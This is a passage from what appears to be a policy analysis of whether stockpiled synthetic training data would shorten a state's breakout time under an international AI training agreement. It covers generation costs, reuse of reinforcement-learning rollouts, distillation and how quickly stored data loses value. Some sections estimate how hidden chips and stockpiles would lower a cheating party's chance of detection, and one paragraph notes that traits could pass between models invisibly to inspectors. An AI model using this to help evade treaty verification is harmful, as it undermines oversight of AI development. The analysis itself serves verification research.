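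H100-equivalents count only a chip's arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other features matter but consider arithmetic speed the most important for training. When chips generate data, however, memory speed is often the limit, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents could take very different times to produce the same dataset.

### Discarded samples and the cost of judging

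A party that wants correct solutions to hard problems has to discard the teacher's failed attempts. If the teacher succeeds once in five attempts (k = 5), generating the 10 trillion tokens takes 117 days on the 10,000 chips, and a stockpile shortens breakout time by 37%. If it succeeds once in ten, generation takes 234 days and a stockpile shortens breakout time by 54%. On these figures, a stockpile would be a substantial advantage even for a party with a moderately large fleet.

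But a party is unlikely to need 10 trillion tokens of hard solutions. Guha and colleagues' OpenThoughts dataset has 1.2 million solutions, and one million solutions of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the dataset in the example. Even if the teacher succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, 10,000 chips would produce a million correct solutions in 2.3 days, and 1,000 chips would do so in 23 days. High rejection rates and very large volumes seldom occur together, so the formula's most extreme savings are improbable.

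The formula also leaves out the computation needed to decide which samples to keep. When a program can decide, for example by running tests on computer code, this takes little of the AI chips' time. A model acting as judge can need far more computation than the teacher. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), the teacher, an eight-billion-parameter model, wrote pairs of answers to users' requests, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged which was better. At commercial prices, writing cost $15.56 and judging cost $1,052.67. The judge reasoned at length before each decision and wrote about 55 times as many tokens as the teacher. On a second task, summarising documents, writing cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78.

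At two FLOP per parameter for each token read or written, judging the answers took about 30 times as much computation as writing them. This is an extreme case, because the teacher model was small and the judge model wrote at length. Still, it means that a stockpile of preferences or carefully graded answers can save more chip time than its token count suggests, because grading takes most of the computation.

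### Small teachers and mixed data

For rewritten web text, the example greatly overstates the saving. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from teachers above about one billion parameters, so a party would have no reason to use one with 100 billion. For their own dataset, FinePhrase, they used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours.

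At that rate, 10,000 chips would generate 10 trillion tokens in about 30 hours. Utilisation is only about 3%, but this hardly matters because the teacher is so small. A complete stockpile would save 7% of the chip time for generation and training, and less than 1% of the whole breakout time. At the speed of REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter teacher, generating the same volume would take 37 days. A party that chose its teachers sensibly would not spend that long on rewriting, so stockpiling would not put it a month ahead.

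Generated text is also usually only part of the training data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a larger collection that included eight trillion generated by DatologyAI. Training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 30 days with the 10,000 chips. Generating eight trillion tokens with an equally large teacher would take another 19 days, or 39% of the total chip time for generation and training. With a teacher like FinePhrase's, generation would take one day, or 3% of the total.

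A party would therefore gain the most time from storing material that only a large model can write. Hugging Face similarly advises developers to use the smallest model that can do the job for pre-training data. For hard problems in reasoning, mathematics and code, it recommends larger models and is less concerned with volume.

### Hidden chips and large fleets

The number of chips does not change the share of chip time spent generating data, but it does change how long the chip work takes relative to the other stages. The next table repeats the original example for three fleet sizes, keeping the other stages at 180 days.

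| H100s | Generation | Main training run | Breakout time without a store | Reduction with a store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 234 days | 175 days | 589 days | 40% |
| 10,000 | 23 days | 17.5 days | 221 days | 11% |
| 100,000 | 2.3 days | 1.8 days | 184 days | 1% |

A party openly using 100,000 chips could generate the whole dataset in a weekend, so a stockpile would barely shorten its breakout time. Even if the other stages took 60 days instead of 180, the stockpile would reduce the total by less than 4%.

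With 1,000 hidden chips, a stockpile would cut breakout time from 589 days to 355. The chips would also spend less time on forbidden or suspicious work, which would lower the risk of detection. If inspectors had a 2% chance each week of discovering the chips while they were running, the party would complete 409 days of generation and training undetected about 31% of the time. If it already had the data and only had to train, which would take 175 days, it would succeed about 60% of the time. The 2% is invented, but any steady risk of discovery would make the shorter run safer.

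A very small fleet would gain less than this pattern suggests. With 100 chips, a stockpile would save more than six years of generation, but training would still take nearly five years, so the party would have to choose a smaller student model or find more chips. Stored data is most useful to a party whose fleet is large enough to complete the training run but small enough that generation would take months.

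A covert party might also combine several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let several groups of around 5,000 chips do a large run together. Two such groups would make up the 10,000-chip fleet in the table. Slow connections between them would hold back training much more than generation. If training utilisation fell to 20%, the main run would take 35 days, and generation's share of the chip time would drop to 40%.

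These reductions are upper limits because they assume that the stages happen one after another. A party with spare chips could generate data while it was still doing research. With 10,000 chips, the 23 days of generation might fit entirely within a two-month research stage, in which case a stockpile would save no time.

The same reservation applies to covert breakout. A party that remains in an agreement like MIRI's may lawfully run models on its declared chips, so its hidden chips do not need to generate any data. In the example, a training run on 1,000 hidden chips would use about 57 billion tokens a day, which roughly 1,300 declared chips could generate. A state with a large declared fleet could therefore supply the data during training. The 40% saving is realistic only if the party cannot generate data on its declared chips during the run, for instance because inspectors have become suspicious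 or the chips are fully occupied. Much of the advantage a covert party gets from a stockpile comes from being allowed to run models, which it can do both before and after it decides to cheat.

A model of the negotiations gives some idea of what saving days or weeks would mean. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its main example, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because computing power keeps growing. The other side must discover the advance and respond within that time. After 18.9 months, the time available falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

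Gan's model has no separate stage for generating data. But if a stockpile cut the follower's time by 23 days throughout the pause, linear interpolation between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement would reach its critical point about three months earlier. A saving of 2.3 days would bring that point forward by about ten days. The follower's time shrinks by only about a week for each month of the pause, so a small reduction in breakout time can shorten an agreement by several times as much. A country close to the frontier would have far more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the smaller saving is probably more realistic for an open race between major powers.

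### A use that needs no breakout

Some stored data can improve a model while the agreement is still in force. For example, a party could use one million stored solutions of 10,000 tokens each to fine-tune an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Training would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 10 billion tokens), a fifth of the level at which the draft requires a report and approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, could finish in three and a half days at 40% utilisation.

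Generating the solutions would not take long either. Hugging Face calculated that its tuned version of gpt-oss-120b would need 454 H100-hours, at a cost of $1,362, to generate a dataset of the same size, 10 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s would take a little over a day. Long solutions take up more memory than the rewritten web pages in Hugging Face's test, so they would be slower to generate, and discarding failed solutions would add to the cost. Even at ten times the price, the party would have little reason to keep a stockpile just to avoid this expense.

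Some much larger models would take about as much computation to fine-tune. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so fine-tuning it on the same solutions would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model would not fit on sixteen H100s, so the party would need a larger cluster in a declared facility. The run would still not need approval there, because the draft sets its limits by computation alone.

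Guha and colleagues more than doubled a small model's average score by training it on their 1.2 million solutions, which suggests that such a run can achieve a good deal. A party could repeat the exercise as its teacher models and selection of problems improved, and it would enter any breakout with a better starting model. Breakout time is counted only from the decision to break or leave the agreement, so it would not include any of this earlier work. One remedy in the draft is that the head of its technical body can change the training limits immediately when delay would pose a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

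### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not fit the formulas, because the new model produces most of its own training data, generating a new batch of attempts at every step. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each step. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for answers with longer reasoning.

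The length of the answers explains much of this variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models, one with eight billion parameters and one with 30 billion. In a first stage with short answers, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In a second stage with long reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and the other chips had to wait for them to finish. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks used 1,697 chip-hours in all, five times as many as the project's other training stages combined.

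Scoring can also be a large part of the work. A typical training step in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* lasted 413 seconds, of which about 300 went to writing answers, about 85 to judging them, and about 10 to updating the model.

Storing all these attempts in advance would save a party between half and nine-tenths of the time for this stage, but it isn't possible because each update changes the model. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers must therefore keep generating new attempts rather than reuse old ones. Developers do tolerate a small delay, training the model on attempts by a slightly earlier version of itself and correcting for the difference. Such corrections are much less reliable for attempts by entirely different models, which are what a stockpile made years earlier would contain.

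Extra chips do not remove the reinforcement learning stage either, since each step depends on the result of the one before. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for an advanced reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At that pace, the 1,700 steps in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training would take 18 to 24 days. A larger fleet can make more attempts at once, but it still has to wait for the longest one. For a party with 100,000 chips, reinforcement learning could therefore take much longer than the four days it took, in the example, to generate the stored data and complete the main training run.

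The party can collect tasks in advance, test the programs that check them, and discard tasks that are plainly too easy or faulty. It can also fine-tune the new model on stored solutions before reinforcement learning, which would then start with a more capable model and need fewer steps. If this eliminated a quarter of the steps, it would save a quarter of the reinforcement learning time, including scoring and updates. Whether a saving of that size is realistic depends on how much a new model can learn from solutions that a different model wrote.

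## Does data written by one model still suit a different one?

The worked solutions that Guha and colleagues collected from other models more than doubled a small model's score, so data written by one model can clearly help train another. It is still unclear how much of a new model's training such data can replace. That depends on the kind of data and on how closely the new model resembles the one that wrote it.

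### Mistakes the teacher never made

Each token a model writes depends on the text before it. When a student model trains on stored solutions, that earlier text comes from the teacher model, but when the student later works alone, the earlier text is its own, mistakes included. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, Kevin Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions a novice rarely reaches.

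The problem grows with the length of the task. If the student has a 1% chance at each of 100 steps of making a slip that the teacher would never make, it will finish without a slip only 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, it has to continue from a situation that the stored solutions do not cover.

Developers call data on-policy if the model in training, the student, has just written it, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the student wrote it. Reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy data, so it can correct the student's own mistakes, but it usually gives a single score for a whole attempt. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. The student attempts a task, and a second model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have assigned to each token in the attempt. Training then discourages the tokens with low probabilities.

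Stored data becomes off-policy once training begins, even if the model being trained wrote it. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on answers that Qwen3-32B had written, and the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Lu suggests this happens because every batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. The first adjustment therefore changes the model a little, and later training uses the output of a slightly different model.

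### Stored solutions against fresh attempts

In Thinking Machines' main experiment, Lu fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on another model's stored answers to 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts collection, and it reached 60% on AIME 2024. Extrapolating the trend, he estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of further training. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps with 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's computation.

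That is a ninefold saving even with the stored solutions treated as free. When Lu also counted the work of generating them, the saving rose to about thirtyfold. A party with a full stockpile would therefore have reason to stop using it partway through and switch to fresh attempts. However, the two-million figure is an extrapolation, and the stored solutions had already brought the student to 60%.

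Alibaba's own results, which Lu reproduces, follow the same pattern. Its eight-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on a teacher's output. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

On-policy distillation requires a working teacher model but no stored output from it, so a party that has kept its old models can use them as teachers whenever it is free to train. In another of Lu's experiments, a model took 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level in mathematics. A copy without that training reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps with the trained model as its teacher. A new model might therefore recover much of what an old one learned through reinforcement learning without repeating the whole process, although it would resemble its teacher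 less than the copy did.

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so it does little to help the student surpass the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities the student lacks. A party that wants a model better than any it owns will eventually run out of teachers that meet the second condition.

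Later experiments cast doubt on whether the advantage comes from fresh attempts. Lu's comparison changed several things at once, including the amount of data and the feedback that the student received. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only which model wrote the training text. They trained one-billion-parameter Llama students with eight-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% with the students' own attempts and 73% with the teachers' answers.

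The formula for measuring disagreement between teacher and student mattered more. Let p be the teacher's probability for a possible next token and q the student's. Both formulas add up a term for every possible token:

- Forward KL: p × ln(p ÷ q)
- Reverse KL: q × ln(q ÷ p)

If the teacher gives a token a 50% chance and the student gives it 1%, the forward term is almost 2, so training pushes the student hard towards that token. The reverse term is about −0.04, which has hardly any effect. Forward KL therefore gives most weight to what the teacher would write, and reverse KL to what the student would write. Piskorz and colleagues found that accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, and the students' own attempts worked better.

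The students' own attempts did help them with versions of the arithmetic task harder than those they had trained on, though this benefit did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. This exception matters because a breakout would presumably involve problems harder than those in the store. Each student also came from the same model family as its teacher, which gave off-policy data an advantage in these experiments.

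Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested a compromise in which the student attempts every problem once before training, the teacher scores those attempts, and the student then trains on that fixed set. Across 17 teacher-student pairs, this beat training on continually generated attempts in 14 and came close in the other three. It was also up to 11.4 times faster.

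In one case, a student model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 9.0% on four sets of competition problems before training, 26.2% after training on its own fresh attempts, and 39.8% after training on the fixed set. The gain from the fixed set was largest for teacher-student pairs whose next-token predictions initially differed most. In those pairs, the student's fresh attempts tended to grow longer and drift into text that the teacher could not evaluate well.

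The fixed set of data did better than fresh data, but the student itself had written that set. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with attempts written by the teacher, the results were worse in both pairs they tested. A party can stockpile a student's own attempts only if it already has that student and plans to train it further. In that case, it could also prepare the teacher's scores in advance.

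A newly pre-trained model would not benefit immediately either. When the student had no instruction training, the fixed set did worse than fresh attempts because the student's first attempts were too poor to learn from.

### How old can rollouts be in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning uses the scores attached to rollouts as well as their text, so it is more sensitive to which model wrote them. Developers measure a rollout's age in updates, the number of times the model's parameters have changed since the rollout was written.

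The standard correction for a small delay divides the current model's probability for each token by the probability from the version that generated the rollout. A ratio of 1 means that the token's probability has not changed. The usual algorithm, GRPO, limits the influence of tokens whose ratio falls outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

That correction is not enough for long delays. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates on each batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) stored rollouts and used them 32, 64, 128 or 256 updates later. Longer delays slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. When they removed the limit on the ratios, training on data 256 updates old nearly matched training on fresh data at first, then collapsed.

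They concluded that old rollouts still contain useful information but the usual limit discards it. The tokens this limit removes are often words such as "thus" or "verify", where the reasoning could go in several directions. Their own correction works on a whole batch and removes only the most extreme tokens. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of removed tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. They also tried five earlier methods at this delay, including the one in the AReaL training system. Only one remained stable, and it lost accuracy.

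In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) extended the delay to about 1,000 updates and traced the collapse to low-scoring attempts. Training makes the model less likely to write such an attempt, until it would never produce even the opening, but the algorithm keeps adjusting how the model would continue from there. Their correction drops a low-scoring attempt once any token in it has become extremely unlikely, and allows much larger ratios elsewhere.

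| Model | Delay in updates | Nearly fresh rollouts | Old rollouts, usual limit | Old rollouts, new correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 256 | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B (Zheng and colleagues) | 256 | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Zheng and colleagues) | 256 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Tian and colleagues) | Up to 1,023 | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
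| Qwen3-Base-8B (Tian and colleagues) | Up to 1,023 | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

The scores are average percentages on mathematics tests. The two groups used different sets of tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

Tian and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to stockpiling. They used the starting model to generate all the rollouts for 4,096 updates and never refreshed them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7%, compared with 48.0% when they refreshed the rollouts every 1,024 updates. Training on data generated entirely in advance therefore came within 2.3 percentage points of training on refreshed data, at least in mathematics and for a model of this size.

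How far a model moves depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, so counting updates alone can mislead. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models without any special correction and varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes. Whether a run collapsed depended roughly on the product of the two. With 32 updates between refreshes, training collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but continued for about 1,400 updates without a collapse at 8 × 10⁻⁸. A tolerance of 1,000 updates therefore applies only to a particular correction and learning rate.

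On-policy distillation has a related weakness if the party stores the teacher's scores. Storing a score for every possible token takes too much space, so developers keep only some of them. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, point out that a student that has changed may give high probability to tokens the teacher never scored. With reverse KL, accuracy dropped quickly as the stored attempts aged, while forward KL was more robust. A party that still had the teacher could score the attempts again.

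### Updates and years

Rollouts become off-policy when the model is updated, however long they have been stored. If a party stops training a model, stores its rollouts and resumes with the same model ten years later, the rollouts are still on-policy. The results of Tian and colleagues suggest that the party could use them for the early part of a reinforcement learning run, and perhaps for most of it. This is an exception to the rule that a party must generate fresh attempts after a breakout.

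A new model, unlike an updated version of the model that wrote the stored data, may have a different design, different pre-training data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. If the tokens differ, the two models' probabilities cannot be compared token by token, so the usual correction does not apply directly.

Even if both models use the same tokens, small differences in the probabilities they assign compound over a long text. Suppose the new model gives each token in a stored rollout 90% of the probability that the old model gave it. Every ratio is 0.9, well within the usual range, so the algorithm would treat the rollout as nearly fresh. But if the rollout has 1,000 tokens, the new model's chance of writing the whole text is about 10⁻⁴⁶ times the old model's (0.9¹⁰⁰⁰). An algorithm that corrected for the whole text would give the rollout practically no weight. Correcting token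 by token would risk the kind of failure that Tian and colleagues diagnosed, in which training adjusts the model's behaviour in situations it would almost never reach.

All these experiments on reinforcement learning used rollouts from earlier versions of the same model. They show that developers can reuse a model's own recent rollouts for much longer than they once thought, but they provide little evidence about reusing rollouts from a different model. A new model can still imitate the successful rollouts as ordinary worked solutions, but it largely loses the ability to learn from the scores, including those of failed rollouts.

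A party could also save time with the method of Tian and colleagues, which needs only four rounds of generation, instead of 1,024, for a run of 4,096 updates. A large fleet could divide each round among its chips and would rarely have to wait for the longest answer. If this works for frontier models, generating fresh rollouts after a breakout will take less time, so stored ones will be less valuable.

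### Differences in ability and family

A student model can be too weak to learn from an excellent solution. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models often learn less from long chains of reasoning, or from a large teacher's answers, than from simpler material. Models without instruction training had more difficulty and models that specialised in mathematics had less, which suggests that a student needs some knowledge of the subject to follow the solution. This may partly explain why the strongest model in the experiments by Raoof and colleagues produced the least useful rollouts.

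A covert party with few chips might have to train a small student, which could have trouble following a large teacher's solutions. The party could store solutions from teachers of several sizes and run small trials later to choose among them. A major power leaving an agreement openly would more likely train a student larger than its old teachers. That student should have no trouble following the stored solutions, but would learn less from them because it could work out more of their content for itself.

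Some properties pass from one model to another only if the models are closely related. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, though the data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

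The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, so it may not occur in full-scale training. If it does, a party that trained a descendant of its old model on that model's output could pass on traits that no inspection of the text would reveal. A model trained from scratch would be less likely to acquire them. The effect concerns incidental traits, so unrelated models may still be able to learn mathematics or programming from each other's solutions.

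### Which stored data depends least on the student?

The table ranks the main kinds of stored data, starting with the kind that depends least on which model later trains on it.

| Stored data | What the later student needs | Main risk with an unsuitable student |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with automatic checks | The ability to solve some of them, but not all | The tasks are too easy or too hard |
| Rewritten text for pre-training | To be early enough in its training to benefit | The student has already learned the material |
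| Worked solutions | Enough ability to follow them, and a compatible way of reasoning | It imitates the style and cannot recover from its own mistakes |
| Scored rollouts for reinforcement learning | To be the same model, or a recent descendant of it | Corrections fail, and training may collapse |

Tasks are the kind of data that best suits a different model, because the model being trained writes every attempt itself. Zheng and colleagues used one collection of mathematics problems to train six models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues used the same collection for five models.

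The ranking of pre-training text rests more on reasoning than on direct comparison. A model starting pre-training has no established behavior for the text to conflict with, and it learns mostly from human writing, which is off-policy for every model. Text ranks below tasks because it is useful mainly for training a model from scratch or returning one to pre-training, whereas tasks can also improve a finished model.

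Data of a type near the bottom of the table can often be converted to a type higher up. If a party abandons the model that wrote its scored rollouts, it can keep the successful ones as worked solutions. If the new model reasons too differently to learn from those, the party can keep only the questions and the means of checking the answers. Each conversion makes the stockpile useful to more models but discards the results of computation the party has already done. A list of questions with answers also takes much less work to recreate than the millions of attempts that went with it.

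## How quickly does stored data lose its value?

Digital files do not degrade in storage as explosives and fuel do, so a party that keeps good copies of its data will have exactly the same tokens in ten years. They may be worth less by then, for three reasons. The facts and software that the data describes change. Better teacher models appear, and their output can make better training material. Better methods also make it cheaper to generate data of the same quality, so owning the old data saves less. A training agreement could greatly slow progress in teacher models and methods, but it cannot stop the facts and software from changing.

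### Facts and software

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025), a study from Apple and the University of Washington, measured how well models trained on old text predict newer text. The researchers divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on the first snapshot, updated it with each later one in turn, and tested versions of the model spaced about a year apart.

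The table compares the loss of these versions with that of a reference model trained on text from the whole period. A figure of 0.1 means the tested model assigned the correct text about 10% less probability per token than the reference did. A negative figure means the tested model did better.

| Text | Text from the model's own period | Later text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, an AI programming library | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
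| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Answers about English usage | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Documentation for NumPy, a numerical library | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Answers about mathematics | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

For general web pages, the later text was on average about four years newer than the model, so the loss rose by roughly 0.04 a year. The loss rose most for PyTorch, partly because the library only appeared in 2016, after some of the tested versions of the model had finished training. It hardly rose for NumPy, which dates from 1995.

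Old data lost none of its value for mathematics. Li and colleagues found that web pages from before February 2016 helped most with mathematical questions. Mixing more old pages into each update improved results in mathematics but worsened them for Stack Overflow and PyTorch.

Changed facts explain only part of the ageing. In a separate test on names in Wikipedia, loss on later text rose by 0.046 for passages that editors had changed and by 0.025 for passages they had left alone. The age of the data had very little effect on general ability. The model trained only on pages from May 2013 averaged 48.5 on 22 standard tests, while a model trained from scratch on twice as many tokens, from pages across the whole period, averaged 50.6.

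These experiments used ordinary web pages, but a page rewritten by a model contains the same facts as the original and should age similarly. The remedy is to train on both new and old text. One of the best methods in the study drew half of each month's training text from new pages and half from earlier ones. It roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. A stockpile of old text could remain useful for many years as the older half of such a mixture.

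### What would it cost to replace the store?

The effect of cheaper generation is easier to put into a formula. Let G be what the owner spent on generating the store, and let a be the factor by which the cost of equally good data falls each year. After t years, anyone could generate an equivalent store for:

G ÷ aᵗ

The formula gives an upper limit on what the store can save its owner. If a is 3, a third of the original value remains after one year and a ninth after two. The time saved shrinks by the same factor, so the 23.4 days of generation in the earlier example would fall to 7.8 days after one year and 2.6 days after two.

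The figure of 3 comes from research on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year.

More recent estimates for training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for matching a capability that some model already has. It forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

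The cost of generating data depends more directly on the cost of inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-efficient models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition, which reduced suppliers' profit margins. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms, among which they count better training data.

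Other estimates differ widely. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token for matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and performance levels, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because newer models often write more tokens to answer the same question, which a price per token does not capture. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked price categories instead of a fixed level of quality, and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

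The table applies the formula to several of these estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly factor (a) | Value left after one year | After two years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | 1.9 | 53% | 28% | 13 months |
| Tadepalli, average of four efficiency estimates | 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 9 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 | 33% | 11% | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price, low end | 5 | 20% | 4% | 5 months |
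| Gundlach and colleagues, price, high end | 10 | 10% | 1% | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level in science | 40 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 2 months |

A factor of about 3 best suits a state that runs models on its own chips, because such a state pays no supplier's margin and its hardware stays the same. The figure is very uncertain, however, and Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science test behind it.

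All these estimates except Du's hold a test score fixed, but an equal score does not guarantee that a model produces equally good training data. Much of the fall in price comes from small models distilled from larger ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. The cost of generating equally good training data may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of reaching the same score.

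How quickly stored data loses value also depends on how capable a model must be to write it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of 1.7. At those rates, a store that only one of the best models could write would keep 3% of its value after a year, and a store that a weak model could write would keep 59%. So without an agreement, solutions to hard problems, which are the most expensive data to make, would also lose their value fastest.

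Better teachers can reduce a store's value further than the formula implies, because the formula uses the price of data of the same quality as the stored data. Once a much better teacher exists, a party may not want data of that quality at any price. But better data may be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. And Raoof and colleagues found that the strongest teacher does not always produce the best training data.

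### What happens if progress stops?

The rates in the table come from years when developers were free to train new models, and much of the fall in inference costs depends on that freedom. For example, developers train a small model for longer than usual, or distil a large model into it, and then save money each time they run it. According to a rule of thumb that Tadepalli cites, spending 10 to 100 times as much on training can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run. A training cap prevents this for any model whose training would exceed the cap.

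If an agreement froze both training and research, no better teacher model would appear and the cost of producing equally good data would stop falling. The factor a would then approach 1, and the stored data would lose almost no value except through changes in facts and software. Over a long agreement, the value it kept would depend on how complete the freeze was.

| Yearly factor (a) | Value left after five years | After ten years |
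|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete freeze) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 62% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 2% |
| 3 (no freeze) | 0.4% | 0.002% |

An effective agreement therefore preserves the value of stockpiles, because stored data becomes obsolete when AI progress continues despite the agreement. That is not a reason to want a weaker agreement, since the same progress makes new data easier to produce and may reduce the computation needed to train a forbidden model. The party could then break out faster without a stockpile than it once could with one.

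A complete freeze on research would keep the computation needed to replace stored data constant, but the time needed could still fall. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows chip production to continue under monitoring. A party whose lawful fleet of chips doubled could replace its data in half the time, even if methods had not improved. Once an agreement lapsed, research would resume and the stored data would start to lose value again, though this would matter little to a party that used the data within weeks.

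### How complete could a freeze be?

Some evidence suggests that a cap on computation would by itself stop most progress in training efficiency. Tadepalli describes experiments in which Gundlach and other researchers retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700. The other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year. If the cost of generating data fell at the same rate, a store would keep about 65% of its value after five years.

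That figure is probably too low for a real agreement. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI notes that the experiments also left out gains from better data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress. A party still allowed to run its old models can keep improving its data.

Small experiments can also produce new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them under a limit of eight H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that strict hardware controls would not be enough to stop progress in language models.

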